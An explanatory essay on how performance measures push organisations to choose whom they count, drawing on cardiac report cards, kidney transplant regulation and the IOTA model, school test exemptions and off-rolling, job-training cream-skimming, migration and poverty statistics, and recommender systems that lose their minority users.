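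McCabe and colleagues examined the records of 45,977 patients who had a heart attack and shock between 2002 and 2012. About a quarter were in New York, and the rest were in California, Massachusetts, Michigan and New Jersey. The share of New York patients who had stenting rose from 30.5% before the change to 39.7% after it. After adjustment for differences between patients, Healio reports, stenting became 28% more likely in New York and 9% more likely in the other four states, a statistically significant difference.

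*Rates of Invasive Management of Cardiogenic Shock in New York* (Bangalore, Guo and colleagues, 2016) studied the same change by matching 1,063 New York patients with 1,063 similar patients in Michigan, which did not publish results. The table shows the share of patients who had stenting.

| | 2002–2005 | 2006–2007 | 2008–2011 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York | 31.1% | 39.8% | 40.7% |
| Michigan | 41.2% | 52.6% | 57.8% |

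New York's increase is almost the same as in McCabe's study. But stenting rose even more in Michigan, where the rules hadn't changed, so the gap between the states grew from 10 to 17 percentage points. These figures alone provide no evidence that New York's new rule made any difference.

McCabe and colleagues tested whether stenting rose faster in New York than elsewhere, while Bangalore and colleagues put more weight on whether New York had caught up. Both teams found that New York still did less stenting than the states they compared it with. McCabe's team compared New York with four states combined. One of them, Massachusetts, was also publishing results, which may have slowed the increase in that group. Bangalore's team relied mainly on Michigan, where stenting may have been rising unusually fast.

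Sample size probably matters too. Bangalore had only about 2,100 patients spread over two states and three periods, so the estimates are imprecise. The odds of stenting rose by 50% in New York and by 93% in Michigan, but the margins of error overlap, so the true increase could have been at least as large in New York as in Michigan. McCabe's study is better evidence that the rule mattered, because McCabe had more than 20 times as many patients and tested the difference between the increases directly. Bangalore's study is still useful because it shows that doctors were treating more of these patients elsewhere too, so the rule shouldn't be credited with the whole increase in New York.

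McCabe and colleagues also found that the in-hospital death rate among New York's shock patients fell from 47.1% to 35.5%. After adjustment, the risk of death fell by 24% in New York and by 9% in the other states. Extra stenting can't explain all of New York's improvement. The share of patients who had stenting rose by 9.2 percentage points, so even if every additional stent had saved a life, the death rate would have fallen by only 9.2 points, and it fell by 11.6. Other care may have improved. Hospitals also had a new reason to diagnose shock, because a patient in shock no longer counted. If they began to diagnose it in less ill patients, the death rate among shock patients would fall even if no one's care improved, which is known as the Will Rogers phenomenon.

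Some evidence suggests that doctors responded to the wording of the rule. A case was exempt only if the doctor could prove before the procedure that the patient met New York's strict definition of shock. Otherwise, the patient's death would still count on the doctor's record. One way to prove shock is to pass a catheter into the right side of the heart and measure the pressure there. Bangalore and colleagues found that this test became more common among shock patients after the change, while it became rarer among heart attack patients generally. In Healio's *Rates of invasive treatment for cardiogenic shock lag in NY* (2016), Bangalore suggests that the strict definition is the most likely reason New York still lagged.

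### Recent studies

In *Public Reporting in Cardiothoracic Surgery*, Leivaditis, Mulita and colleagues (2026) link public reporting to modest improvements in some outcomes, but also to avoidance of high-risk cases and less willingness to try new techniques. Their review did not pool the results of earlier studies or formally assess each study's risk of bias, so it can't show how large these effects are.

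In *Variation in Likelihood of Undergoing Percutaneous Coronary Intervention for ST-Segment-Elevation Myocardial Infarction*, Nathan, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) examined 178,984 people treated for a serious type of heart attack at 582 US hospitals between 2019 and early 2023. Doctors had already found the blocked artery responsible in every patient. Only 3.5% did not get the usual treatment, stenting to open the artery, but in a quarter of hospitals the figure was above 5%.

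Among patients who had stenting, 6.4% died, almost exactly the share a risk model predicted. Among those who didn't, 21.7% died, compared with a predicted 12.5%. In Penn LDI's *When Hospitals Get Busier, Black Patients Face Higher Death Risk*, Nathan estimates that stenting could have prevented more than 350 deaths. He sees evidence of risk avoidance and argues for reconsidering nationwide public reporting.

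The gap between 12.5% and 21.7% may partly reflect illness that the model did not account for, as with the emergency bowel patients who did not have surgery. Nathan acknowledges that unmeasured factors, including patients' own wishes, may have affected the decisions. The differences between hospitals suggest that some patients' treatment depended on where they went. But a hospital might stent fewer patients because its doctors fear bad figures, because they are more cautious, or because its patients are sicker. Comparing hospitals with and without public reporting would help separate these explanations.

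*Contemporary Management of ST-Elevation Myocardial Infarction-Related Cardiogenic Shock in New York* (Adi, Ramsis and colleagues, 2025) covers patients in shock at 11 New York hospitals between 2016 and 2022. Doctors treated 87% of them invasively and stented 63%, compared with 41% stented in Bangalore's figures for 2008 to 2011. The two groups differ somewhat because Adi and colleagues included only ST-elevation heart attacks, but New York's doctors no longer seem to be avoiding most patients in shock.

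Of the patients whom doctors did not treat invasively, 81% died in hospital, compared with 27% of the others. The most common reasons in the medical notes were uncertainty about brain damage (35%), the wishes of the patient or family (29%) and other medical problems (25%). Some of these decisions were surely justified triage. In 2010, New York had also stopped counting some patients in a coma after cardiac arrest, as Strom, McCabe and Waldo (2017) explain in *Management of Patients With Cardiac Arrest Complicating Myocardial Infarction in New York*. Doctors therefore had less reason to worry about how those cases would affect their figures. Adi and colleagues nevertheless think risk aversion plays a role for many patients. It would be hard to detect in medical notes, since few doctors would write down that they had refused a patient to protect their own record.

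## Organ transplants judged by survival rates and by counts

The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) runs the federal insurance that pays for most US kidney transplants. From 2007, it could stop funding a programme if too many patients died or lost the new organ within a year of the operation. Losing that funding could close a programme, a harsher penalty than the damage a bad report card could do to a heart surgeon's reputation. In 2025, CMS began to pay many of the same hospitals largely for doing more transplants.

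CMS's *Medicare Program; Hospital Conditions of Participation* (2007) replaced a system that relied on complaints and on programmes reporting their own problems. *Performance Scores and Strategic Choices of Kidney Transplant Centers* (Ng, 2024) describes the new rule. Every six months, a national registry compared the number of deaths among each programme's recent transplant patients with the number a risk model predicted. CMS flagged a programme if deaths were more than 1.5 times the prediction and the excess was unlikely to be due to chance. It applied the same test to failures of the transplanted organ, or *graft*. A programme flagged again within 30 months could lose its funding, though most such programmes appealed and stayed open while they tried to improve.

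Deaths on the waiting list didn't count, so a programme, like a surgeon, could protect its score by refusing risky patients. It could also refuse risky organs. When a deceased donor's kidney becomes available, a national computer system ranks the compatible patients and alerts their programmes, which have an hour to accept or decline. They don't have to tell the patient. Lloyd Ratner, a transplant director at Columbia in New York, told the *New York Times* in 2012 that a couple of bad outcomes made surgeons more cautious, and that "you can always find a reason to turn organs down".

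### What happened after a bad score

Schold (2014) reports in *Regulation and Accountable Care in Kidney Transplantation* that the number of US kidney transplants rose every year from 1989 to 2006, when it reached 17,095, and then stalled while demand kept growing. The timing suggests the new rule could have caused the stall, but many other things affect the supply of kidneys.

Comparisons between programmes are more informative. Schold, Buccini and colleagues (2013), in *Association of Center Performance Evaluations and Kidney Transplant Volume*, followed 203 programmes from 2007 to 2009. The 46 with at least one low rating did 22.4 fewer transplants on average by the end, while the others did 7.8 more. White, Zinsser and colleagues (2015) found that volume fell by 38%, or 766 transplants, between 2006 and 2011 at programmes that kept failing the standards. Those programmes' use of kidneys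 from older or less healthy donors fell by 55%. Programmes that met the standards made up for most of the lost volume, doing 638 (6%) more transplants. White and colleagues found no sign that programmes across the country had turned away from riskier patients or kidneys.

Programmes with low ratings may have shrunk for other reasons. Insurers and referring doctors who see a bad score can send patients elsewhere, and a programme that really is unsafe should do fewer transplants until it improves.

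The earlier *Kidney Transplant Volume and Outcomes Trends in the Era Surrounding Initiation* (White, Zinsser and colleagues, 2013) shows two ways that programmes recovered after CMS cited them for poor outcomes. It examined 15 programmes that appealed, of which eight shrank by more than a fifth and seven did not. The table compares the year that ended 12 months before CMS inspected them with the year that began 12 months after. Excess failures are graft failures beyond the number the risk model predicted.

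| | Transplants before | Transplants after | Excess failures before | Excess failures after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight that shrank | 525 | 248 | 34.8 | 1.1 |
| Seven that did not | 400 | 467 | 15.3 | 3.0 |

The seven programmes in the second row improved their results while treating more people. The eight in the first row had about 34 fewer excess failures but did 277 fewer transplants. Some of the improvement in both groups was probably regression to the mean, since CMS picks out programmes after an unusually bad period.

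Programmes with low ratings also removed people from their waiting lists at a higher rate. Schold, Buccini and colleagues (2016), in *Wait List Removals and Transplant Rates Are Significantly Associated with Transplant Center*, studied 315,796 people waiting for a kidney between 2007 and 2014. Programmes that had received a low rating removed people as "too sick", or for miscellaneous reasons, at a rate of 68 per 1,000 patient-years, against 44.6 elsewhere. After removal, these people had a death rate 10% lower than that of people removed by other programmes, which suggests that low-rated programmes were removing healthier patients rather than simply having sicker ones.

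*Do transplant centers change strategies after a poor performance?* (Ng, 2024) gives little evidence on whether being flagged for poor performance changes what programmes do. Ng compared programmes that had just crossed the threshold for a flag with programmes that had just avoided it. The two groups should be similar in quality, so a difference in what they did next would probably come from the flag. Ng found no significant change in the number of transplants, the riskiness of the kidneys or the kind of patients on the list. But the main comparison used only 59 observations, and its margin of error runs from a two-thirds fall in transplants to nearly a fourfold rise. When Ng used all 2,278 observations and assumed simple curves for the relationship between scores and volume, flagged programmes did 45% to 62% fewer transplants, but Ng doubts that those curves fit the data.

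### Refusing kidneys before a bad score

Programmes may also have changed their behaviour before CMS flagged them, and a comparison at the threshold would miss that change. Surgeons told Ng that they tracked their own ratio of observed to expected deaths between official reports. In *Performance Scores and Strategic Choices*, Ng reconstructed that ratio for the day of each kidney offer between 2003 and 2012. Programmes with a ratio below 0.5 were at little risk of being flagged, so Ng used them as the comparison group.

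After 2007, programmes with ratios close to 1.5 became 6.1 percentage points less likely to accept a kidney than the comparison group, a 22% drop from the average acceptance rate. Programmes with ratios between about 0.6 and 1.2 became especially wary of riskier transplants, while those nearer the threshold turned down more of both safe and risky ones. Small programmes reacted more strongly, probably because one death changes their ratio more. This is the best evidence that the rule itself changed decisions, because Ng could compare similar offers to the same programme at times when it had more or less to lose.

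Yet Ng found little change in deaths within a year of a patient's first kidney offer, and the share of kidneys that nobody used stayed fairly stable. Ng's explanation is that a refused kidney usually went to someone further down the list, at a programme with a safer score, so a different patient received the transplant.

A year may be too short to see the harm, since dialysis can keep people alive while they wait. *Risk Aversion, Organ Utilization and Changing Behavior* describes research by Husain and colleagues on 280,041 people waiting for kidneys. Among those whose programme had declined at least one offer for them, about 30% eventually died or came off the list. Some would have died anyway, and some of the kidneys may have been poor matches, so this figure doesn't measure how many deaths the refusals caused.

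People waiting for a heart can't fall back on dialysis. In a study of 9,628 of them by Choi and colleagues, cited in the same review, each 10% rise in a programme's acceptance rate was associated with 27% fewer deaths on the waiting list and no worse survival five years after transplant. *Policy Optimization for Dynamic Heart Transplant Allocation* (2025) reports simulations in which overall results improved drastically when programmes had to take the hearts they were offered. A simulation can't include everything a surgeon knows about a patient, but both results suggest that patients do better overall when programmes accept more of the hearts they are offered.

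### New measures

In 2019, CMS stopped using outcomes to decide whether to re-approve transplant programmes. It said the requirement had led to programmes "potentially avoiding performing transplant procedures on certain patients and many organs going unused", as quoted in Relias Media's *CMS Publishes Final Rules to Reduce Regulatory Paperwork Burdens*. New programmes must still meet outcome requirements for their first approval, according to CMS's *The Standard Organ Transplant Program Survey Protocol* (2026).

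The national transplant network still reviews programmes with poor survival. In July 2022 it replaced its one-year graft measure with one covering the first 90 days and another covering the rest of the year for grafts that lasted that long (Malamon, Ho and colleagues, 2023, *An evaluation of the organ procurement and transplantation network's expanded post-transplant performance*). Programmes now also face scrutiny over deaths before transplant and the share of organ offers they accept, according to *Variability in clinical triggers for organ donation referrals*.

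These added measures cover people whom the survival rate left out. A programme that refuses every risky kidney will have a low acceptance rate, and more of its patients may die waiting. But both measures are still rates, and a programme can change who or what they count. It could put only healthier people on its waiting list. It could also ask not to be offered the kinds of kidney it usually refuses, which would raise its acceptance rate if those kidneys no longer counted as offers.

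Survival after transplant is a poor guide to the rest of a programme's work. *Associations Among Different Domains of Quality Among US Liver Transplant Programs* found no correlation among graft survival, waiting-list deaths and the use of lower-quality livers between 2014 and 2019.

### Paying for more transplants

The Increasing Organ Transplant Access (IOTA) model began on 1 July 2025 and will run for six years. CMS divided the country into organ-donation areas, chose some at random and required the eligible kidney transplant hospitals there to take part. The requirement covered 103 hospitals, about half of those eligible.

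CMS's *Medicare Program; Alternative Payment Model Updates and the Increasing Organ Transplant Access* (2026) sets out the current rules. Each hospital gets a score out of 100, based on how many transplants it does compared with its own target, how readily it accepts organ offers, and how many of its grafts survive. If the score is above 60, CMS subtracts 60, divides by 40 and multiplies by $15,000 to get a bonus for each Medicare transplant. A hospital that scores 80 and does 100 of these transplants would receive $750,000. From the second year, which began in July 2026, a hospital with a score of 40 or less must pay CMS up to $2,000 per transplant.

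Graft survival is worth at most 20 points, according to CMS's *Increasing Organ Transplant Access Performance Year 2 Model Update*. A hospital with the worst graft survival in the country could still score 80 and earn $7,500 per transplant, while a hospital that earned all 20 of those points and no others would owe money. The number of transplants raises the score and also multiplies the bonus.

In the first year, CMS did not adjust graft survival for risk, so a hospital could lose points by accepting sicker patients or worse kidneys. CMS now adjusts for patient and donor characteristics and excludes most transplants that include another organ. Another amendment extends the bonus to patients in private Medicare plans. Until then, a hospital could earn more by giving a kidney to someone in traditional Medicare than to an otherwise identical patient in a private plan.

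### What a count rewards

IOTA's main measure counts operations, which is cruder than the total objective. A hospital might do 100 transplants a year, 95 of which still work a year later. Accepting ten poorer kidneys it would once have refused raises its count to 110, however many of them work. If eight work, graft survival falls from 95% to 93.6%, but eight more people have a working kidney. If only two work, survival falls to 88.2%, and eight people have been through major surgery for little or no lasting gain.

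Like the total objective, a count of transplants does not measure how much each patient benefits. A patient who would do well on dialysis for years adds as much to the count as one who is likely to die soon without a transplant. The three measures also don't cover living donors, who give up a healthy kidney. A hospital under pressure to do more transplants might accept donors for whom donating is riskier.

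The model has some protection against this. Graft survival still affects the score, and CMS can remove a hospital that breaks the transplant network's rules. Hospitals must publish how they choose patients for their waiting lists and, by the end of the second year, how they choose living donors. When a Medicare patient becomes ineligible for organ offers, the hospital must tell the patient within ten days and explain why. That could make it harder to carry out the kind of quiet removals that Schold and colleagues suspected. However, CMS dropped a requirement that hospitals go through declined offers with patients, according to its *Increasing Organ Transplant Access (IOTA) Model Frequently Asked Questions*.

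For kidneys, the case for judging hospitals by the number of transplants they do is fairly strong at present. Schold writes that transplants usually lengthen life compared with dialysis, even for patients with several illnesses and for kidneys from riskier donors. If hospitals are refusing many kidneys that would help someone, rewarding them for accepting more will mostly do good. The case would weaken if hospitals were already using nearly every worthwhile kidney, because extra transplants would then require worse organs or riskier living donors.

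It is too early to know how well IOTA works. Its first year ended on 30 June 2026, and patients who received a kidney that month won't reach the one-year mark until June 2027. CMS expects the 2026 amendments to increase federal savings by $60 million, but an older kidney scheme, Kidney Care Choices, is a reason for caution. In 2023, it raised the share of patients who started dialysis in the recommended way by 31% but increased net Medicare spending by $304.8 million, mostly through bonuses (McNulty, 2026, *Nephrologists Weigh Wins, Losses From 5 Years of Value-Based Kidney Care*).

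Because CMS chose the areas at random, researchers will be able to compare hospitals inside and outside IOTA with less worry that the two groups differed from the start. But the hospitals draw on a shared supply of deceased donors' kidneys. If those in IOTA accept kidneys that would otherwise have gone to patients elsewhere, their transplant counts will rise, the others' will fall, and the comparison will overstate IOTA's benefit. The national number of transplants, and deaths among everyone waiting, would help show whether more people had benefited.

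Even a good evaluation of IOTA won't settle whether totals work better than averages. Programmes risked closure under the 2007 rule, while under IOTA they can earn a bonus or incur a small penalty. IOTA also rewards offer acceptance and graft survival as well as volume. Hospitals may respond differently to the two policies because of the size of the stakes.

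## Schools, job training and national statistics

State schools have less freedom than transplant programmes to refuse people, since they usually have to teach the children who live nearby. But they can often influence whose results count. A school may be able to put a weak pupil in an exempt category or keep her at home on test day, and some schools remove pupils from their rolls before the exams.

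### Keeping weak pupils out of the results

Florida introduced new state tests in the 1996–97 school year and used the results to identify low-performing schools. The results left out pupils with most kinds of disability, so a school could raise its results by having a weak pupil classified as disabled. Figlio and Getzler (2002), in *Accountability, Ability and Disability*, looked for this practice in the records of every pupil from kindergarten to eighth grade in six large Florida counties between 1991 and 1999.

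Fourth grade was the first in which test results had consequences for the school. If schools were responding to the tests, they should have moved more pupils into exempt categories between third and fourth grade after the tests began. This happened only among pupils poor enough to get free school lunches, for whom the rate rose from 3.3% to 3.8%. The rate for better-off pupils stayed at 1.9%, and rates changed little in the neighbouring grades.

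Figlio and Getzler also compared the same pupils before and after testing began. Their simplest estimate was that the tests raised a pupil's chance of being in an exempt category by 5.6 percentage points. That seems too high, because the share of all pupils in these categories rose only from 8.8% to 10.8% in the first three years of testing, and it had been rising before. When they allowed for the existing trend, the estimate fell to one point for better-off pupils and was about four points higher for poorer pupils. In two of the counties, allowing each income group its own trend cut the difference between the groups to 1.6 points.

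Florida's schools probably did reclassify weak pupils, but it is unclear how many. Hanushek and Raymond compared whole states and found no link between strict accountability and special education rates once they allowed for trends. Reclassification could help or harm the pupils themselves. A reclassified pupil stays in school and may get extra help, since special education costs about 1.9 times as much per pupil as ordinary teaching. But she may also be put in a class that doesn't suit her and take a place that another child needed more.

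The rules in Texas made it easier to predict which pupils a school would want to leave out. During the 1990s the state rated schools mainly on the share of pupils who passed its tests. From 1994, White, Hispanic, Black and poor pupils each had to reach the required pass rate too, if the group was large enough. About a quarter of pupils did not count toward the rating, mostly because they were in special education. Pupils could also be exempt because of absence, limited English or a recent move.

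Cullen and Reback (2006), in *Tinkering Toward Accolades*, used the previous year's results to predict which groups would hold a school back from a higher rating. They compared how exemptions changed for different groups in the same school and year. Exemptions rose by 0.6 percentage points more in the groups that were holding the school back, or by 1.7 points after also allowing for each group's own trend at that school. The increases were 2.3 points for Hispanic pupils and 3.9 points for Black pupils, about 7% and 14% of their usual exemption rates. White pupils showed no similar rise. Texas had set separate pass rates so that schools would work to improve every group, but the rule also gave schools a reason to exempt weak pupils in the groups it was meant to help.

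Cullen and Reback call the gaming "moderate". It may have been limited partly because exempting a pupil helps a school only if it could raise the school's rating. When exemptions became more likely to do so from one year to the next, schools aiming for the same rating as before exempted an extra 0.41% of their pupils.

Suspending weak pupils is a cruder way to change who takes the test. Education Week (2006) reports that David Figlio studied 41,803 incidents in which two pupils were suspended together, at 504 Florida schools. Comparing pupils in the same incident removes many of the differences between offences. Lower-achieving pupils were suspended for an average of 2.35 days, compared with 1.91 for higher-achieving ones. The gap widened around the time of the tests, and only in the grades whose results counted. The weaker pupils may have had worse disciplinary records, but that wouldn't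 explain this pattern.

A spokeswoman for Florida's education department replied that a 2002 change rewarded schools for improvement, so they would no longer gain by keeping weak pupils away from tests. That is only partly right. Suppose a school's average score was 60 last year and would be 62 this year if everyone took the test. If suspending weak pupils raises it to 64, the improvement doubles. The following year the school has to improve on 64, which is harder unless it suspends weak pupils again. A state could instead measure each pupil's progress, but then a school would gain by keeping out whoever was likely to progress least.

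### Who turns up for the test in Chile

Evidence from Chile shows that the mix of test-takers can change without a fall in total attendance. Chilean schools that do badly in national tests can lose pupils, teacher bonuses and, since 2012, their right to stay open. Bennett, Neilson and Rojas Souyet (2026), in *Beyond Exclusion*, used daily attendance records from 2011 to 2017 to estimate how a test changed attendance. Among second graders, attendance fell by about seven percentage points for the weakest pupils and rose by about three for stronger ones. Across all pupils it rose by about one point, so an official who checked only the total would have missed the fall among the weakest.

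Chile also runs trial tests that have no consequences for schools, and Bennett and colleagues found that these had no effect on attendance at any level of ability. The stakes must therefore matter, not just children's anxiety about tests, though schools weren't necessarily telling weak pupils to stay away. In a survey, stronger pupils were more likely to know the date of the test and to tell their parents. A school can improve its average by making sure its best pupils come. By sixth grade the weakest pupils were no longer missing the test, but stronger pupils were still more likely than usual to attend.

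Bennett and colleagues also predicted each school's test-day attendance as if it were an ordinary day. They compared the predictions with actual attendance and judged that about 20% of schools were behaving strategically. These schools were three times as likely as the others to be at risk of closure, although they had a similar share of disadvantaged pupils.

### English pupils who leave before their exams

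A pupil off-rolled by an English school loses her place there, unlike the exempt pupils in Texas, who stayed at school. As of 2025, league tables for the exams taken at 16 covered only pupils who were on a school's roll in January of Year 11, the final year. FFT Education Datalab's *Three options for reflecting pupil movements in Key Stage 4 performance measures* (2025) looks at how the tables could account for pupils who leave before then.

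About 609,000 pupils were in Year 7, the first year of secondary school, in January 2020. By the time of their exams, 15% had left the school where they started, and disadvantaged pupils were twice as likely as others to have moved school or left mainstream education. About 46,000 had left the national year group counted in the tables. FFT Education Datalab traced 22,000 of them to places outside mainstream state schools but could find no destination for the other 24,000, some of whom had probably emigrated.

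The Education Policy Institute, a research group, tried to rule out innocent explanations for pupils leaving by setting aside formal expulsions and moves that looked like family decisions, such as moving house. Schools Week's *One in 12 secondary pupils removed from school roll in unexplained exits* reports that this left 8.1% of the pupils due to finish in 2017 with an unexplained exit, up from 7.8% in the 2011 group. The Independent reports that 6% of secondary schools accounted for 23% of these exits. The concentration suggests that some schools were pushing pupils out, but a school with many disadvantaged pupils would also expect more of them to leave. FFT Education Datalab doesn't think anyone can measure off-rolling from the data alone.

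For most schools, departures make little difference to the published results. FFT Education Datalab recalculated schools' Progress 8 scores, which compare pupils' results with those of pupils who had done similarly well at primary school. Accounting for leavers and joiners changed the score by no more than 0.1, or a tenth of a grade per subject, at 77% of schools, but lowered it by at least half a grade per subject at six. Those six schools may have lost weak pupils or gained pupils who made a lot of progress.

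Expulsion is easier to study because it leaves a record. *Autonomous Schools and Strategic Pupil Exclusion* (Machin and Sandi, 2018) examined academies, which are state-funded schools with more autonomy than ordinary state schools. Academies that opened before 2010 improved their exam results but also expelled more Year 11 pupils. Across all state secondary schools, almost 80% of Year 11 expulsions came before the January count, compared with well under half in earlier school years. Schools may have timed these expulsions to improve their reported results, although head teachers may also be reluctant to expel someone just before final exams.

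Even so, Machin and Sandi found little sign that the academies were expelling pupils to improve their results. The pupils they expelled were no weaker than those expelled by other schools, and more of them could still take their exams at the old school. The academies with the biggest rises in expulsions were not the ones with the biggest gains in results. Machin and Sandi also put the expelled pupils back into the figures. To account for the academies' improvement, each of these pupils would have had to lower the results of everyone else in the year by more than 0.3 standard deviations, an implausibly large effect. Strict discipline is a better explanation. But this evidence doesn't settle how common off-rolling is, because off-rolling means removing pupils without permanently excluding them.

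England has closed one loophole. If a school moved a pupil from Year 11 down to Year 10 in the 2025 data check, the pupil counts in its 2026 results even after leaving, according to the Department for Education's *Remove a pupil that has been added back to the data* (2026). The government has also set out how it will hold schools to account as part of a major overhaul, according to Tes' *How schools will be measured under DfE reforms* (2026), so more changes may follow.

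### Choosing trainees who will find work anyway

Job-training centres can choose more freely than schools because they usually have far fewer places than eligible people. The US Job Training Partnership Act of 1982 paid local centres to train poor and unemployed people. The federal government set standards for the share of trainees who had a job when they left and for their wages. It later set standards for their employment and pay about three months after leaving. States could give bonuses to centres that beat the standards. Only formally enrolled trainees counted, so the easy way for a centre to do well was to enrol people who would soon have found work anyway, a practice economists call *cream-skimming*.

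Anderson, Burkhauser and Raymond (1993) compared trainees with the wider eligible population and concluded that selection had raised the programme's job-placement rate. But the centres' staff may not have done all the selecting. Heckman and Smith (2004), in *The Determinants of Participation in a Social Program*, split participation into five stages: eligibility, awareness, application, acceptance and enrolment. Much of the difference between groups arose before staff made any decisions, because many eligible people didn't know they qualified or chose not to apply.

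Staff can also resist the incentive to choose applicants who would raise their centre's score. Heckman, Smith and Taber (1996), in *What Do Bureaucrats Do?*, studied which applicants were accepted at a centre in Corpus Christi, Texas. The staff tended to favour those with the worst prospects, even though accepting them could lower the centre's score. This was only one of hundreds of centres in the programme, so it can't represent them all.

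A large experiment randomly assigned accepted applicants either to the programme or to a control group that couldn't join it. The difference in later earnings between the two groups gives the average benefit. To check whether the standards tracked benefit, *The Performance of Performance Standards* (Heckman, Heinrich and Smith, 2002) compared such estimates with the short-term results on which the government judged centres. The two were only weakly related, and sometimes a group with better short-term results had gained less.

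They also found that cream-skimming neither wasted nor saved much money, because training helped people who would have done well without it about as much as people who would have done badly. The clinic, by contrast, lost a lot of benefit by choosing P, because Q had far more to gain. Cream-skimming may still be unfair, since it gives help to people who are already better off. The more serious problem for the government was that a centre's score was a poor guide to whether its training worked.

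### Income per resident and income per natural

A country's average income changes when people cross its borders. Suppose a rich country has nine residents who each earn $50,000, and a poor country has ten, nine who earn $4,000 and one who earns $5,000. The higher earner in the poor country moves to the rich one, where she earns $20,000 and her work raises everyone else's income by $500. The people she left behind each gain $50 because they face less competition for jobs.

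| | Before the move | After the move |
|---|---|---|
| Income per resident, rich country | $50,000 | $47,450 |
| Income per resident, poor country | $4,100 | $4,050 |
| Income per person born in the rich country | $50,000 | $50,500 |
| Income per person born in the poor country | $4,100 | $5,645 |

All 19 people are richer, but income per resident has fallen in both countries because the migrant earned more than the average in the country she left and now earns less than the average in the country she joined. This is the Will Rogers phenomenon in reverse. If both governments had wanted the highest income per resident, hers would have tried to stop her leaving and the other would have refused to let her in.

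Clemens and Pritchett (2008), in *Income per Natural*, propose the measure in the bottom two rows. A country's *naturals* are the people born there, wherever they now live. Moving abroad can change a person's income but not which country's average includes her, so when everyone gains, every country's average rises. They estimate that 43 million people live in a group of countries whose combined income per natural is 50% higher than their combined income per resident. For 1.1 billion people the difference is more than 10%.

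Some of that difference may exist because the people who emigrate would have earned more than their neighbours anyway, but Clemens and Pritchett roughly estimate that three quarters of it is the effect of moving. Their measure also counts immigrants' incomes toward the countries they came from, so a government that cared only about its naturals would have no reason to treat immigrants well. Income per resident remains the better measure of what a country's economy produces for the people living in it.

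### When the poor die, poverty falls

In a country of 1,000 people, 200 of whom are poor, the poverty rate is 20%. If 20 of the poor die of a treatable disease, 180 of the remaining 980 people are poor, and the rate falls to 18.4%. Counting poor people instead of using the rate doesn't avoid the problem, since the count falls too. A health programme that saved the 20 would make both figures look worse than if they had died.

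Kanbur and Mukherjee (2007) describe this paradox in *Premature Mortality and Poverty Measurement*. They correct for it by choosing a normal lifespan and counting people who die early until they would have reached it, with an income that the statistician assigns for the missing years. If the 20 people who died still count as poor, the poverty rate stays at 20%.

The difficulty is deciding what income to assign to the dead. If they keep the income they had, their deaths leave measured poverty unchanged, but many people would say that dying young is itself a severe deprivation. Lefebvre, Pestieau and Ponthière (2013), in *Measuring Poverty without the Mortality Paradox*, suggest using the income at which a person would be indifferent between living on and dying. If that is lower than the person's actual income, an early death increases poverty on any measure that accounts for how far people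 fall below the poverty line. But the result then depends on a judgement about how bad a life must be to be no better than death.

This error can occur even if nobody wants poor people to die. It matters most in comparisons, because a country where the poor die young will look less poor than it should.

### What makes selection strong or weak

Selection was strongest where an organization could decide who counted and nobody checked. In 2011 Chilean officials found that about half of the certificates exempting pupils from national tests broke the rules. From 2012 they required a registered health professional to issue each certificate, and exemptions fell. After Texas tightened the way it identified pupils who had recently moved, the number exempted on that ground also fell. Job-training centres had wide discretion too, but much of the sorting took place before people reached them.

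The size of the reward also mattered. Texas schools exempted more pupils in the groups that were keeping them from a higher rating, and Chile's strategic schools were disproportionately those at risk of closure. A similar incentive had less effect on staff in Corpus Christi, who wanted to help the hardest cases and would not have lost their jobs over one weak trainee.

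## How recommenders lose the users they serve badly

Schools and training centres have staff who decide whom to count, but a recommender system can lose users as a by-product of its training.

Engineers usually train such a system to minimize its average error over current users. An error might be a video that the user skips or a word that a speech recognizer mishears. If most users share a taste or an accent, they dominate the average, and training fits the system to them. The minority gets worse service, so more of them leave. When engineers retrain the system on the remaining users, the minority counts for even less, and its service gets worse again.

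*Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues, 2018) introduced the idea that a system can lose the users it serves badly. The paper's first example is speech recognizers that work well on average but badly for people with minority accents. If those people stop using the product, they also stop supplying the recordings that could have improved it.

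Recommenders can show different things to different people and still serve minorities badly, because many of them summarize everyone's tastes with a limited number of patterns. The method that *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca, 2026) describes as the basis of much modern practice typically uses between 20 and 100. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (2025) analyses a simplified recommender whose majority and minority users like completely different items. When that recommender has too few patterns to cover everyone, it loses the minority's preferences first, because they account for the least data.

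### A model of who stays

Zhang, Tekin and colleagues (2019), in *Group Retention when Using Machine Learning in Sequential Decision Making*, use a simple equation for the number of users in a group:

N(t+1) = N(t) × π(t) + β

A group has N(t) users now and gains β newcomers each period. Its *retention*, π(t), is the probability that a current user is still a user in the next period, which depends on how well the system serves the group.

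Suppose a dictation app has a single setting between 0 and 1. Speakers with accent A do best at 0 and speakers with accent B do best at 1. A user's error is the square of the distance between the setting and their ideal. If B speakers are 40% of users, the average error at setting x is 0.6x² + 0.4(1 − x)², which is smallest when x is 0.4. In general, the setting that minimizes average error equals B's share of users.

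Every month 600 A speakers and 400 B speakers join. A user with error e stays each month with probability 0.9 × (1 − e), so even a user with zero error has a 10% chance of leaving. In the first month A speakers have an error of 0.16 and B speakers have an error of 0.36, so 76% of A speakers stay but only 58% of B speakers do. The table shows the app over three rounds of retraining and then where it settles. The last column shows the result of applying each month's setting to the 60–40 mix of people who join.

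| Month | A users | B users | B's share | B's retention | Average error, current users | Average error if nobody had left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 600 | 400 | 40.0% | 58% | 0.240 | 0.240 |
| 2 | 1,054 | 630 | 37.4% | 55% | 0.234 | 0.241 |
| 3 | 1,415 | 745 | 34.5% | 51% | 0.226 | 0.243 |
| 4 | 1,722 | 783 | 31.3% | 47% | 0.215 | 0.248 |
| Long run | about 5,700 | about 460 | 7.4% | 13% | 0.069 | 0.346 |

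The app would be getting worse for the mix of people who join, but the company would see its average error fall every month and might conclude that the app was improving.

If the company had kept counting everyone who had ever joined, the app would have behaved the same way in the first month, because nobody had left yet and a setting of 0.4 was best for the average. After that, the setting would have stayed at 0.4, and B's share would have settled at about 28% instead of 7%. B speakers would still have received the worse service, but it would not have deteriorated. The app doesn't need to gain anything from their departure for service to deteriorate, unlike systems that gain from steering their user base.

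Zhang and colleagues prove that a gap of this kind keeps growing once it opens if three conditions hold. The groups must start in the same proportions as their newcomers, both must be growing at first, and whenever one group's share rises, its retention must rise and the other group's must fall. Whichever group has the higher retention at the start then gains share in every later period. If the two groups start with equal retention, their shares stay the same.

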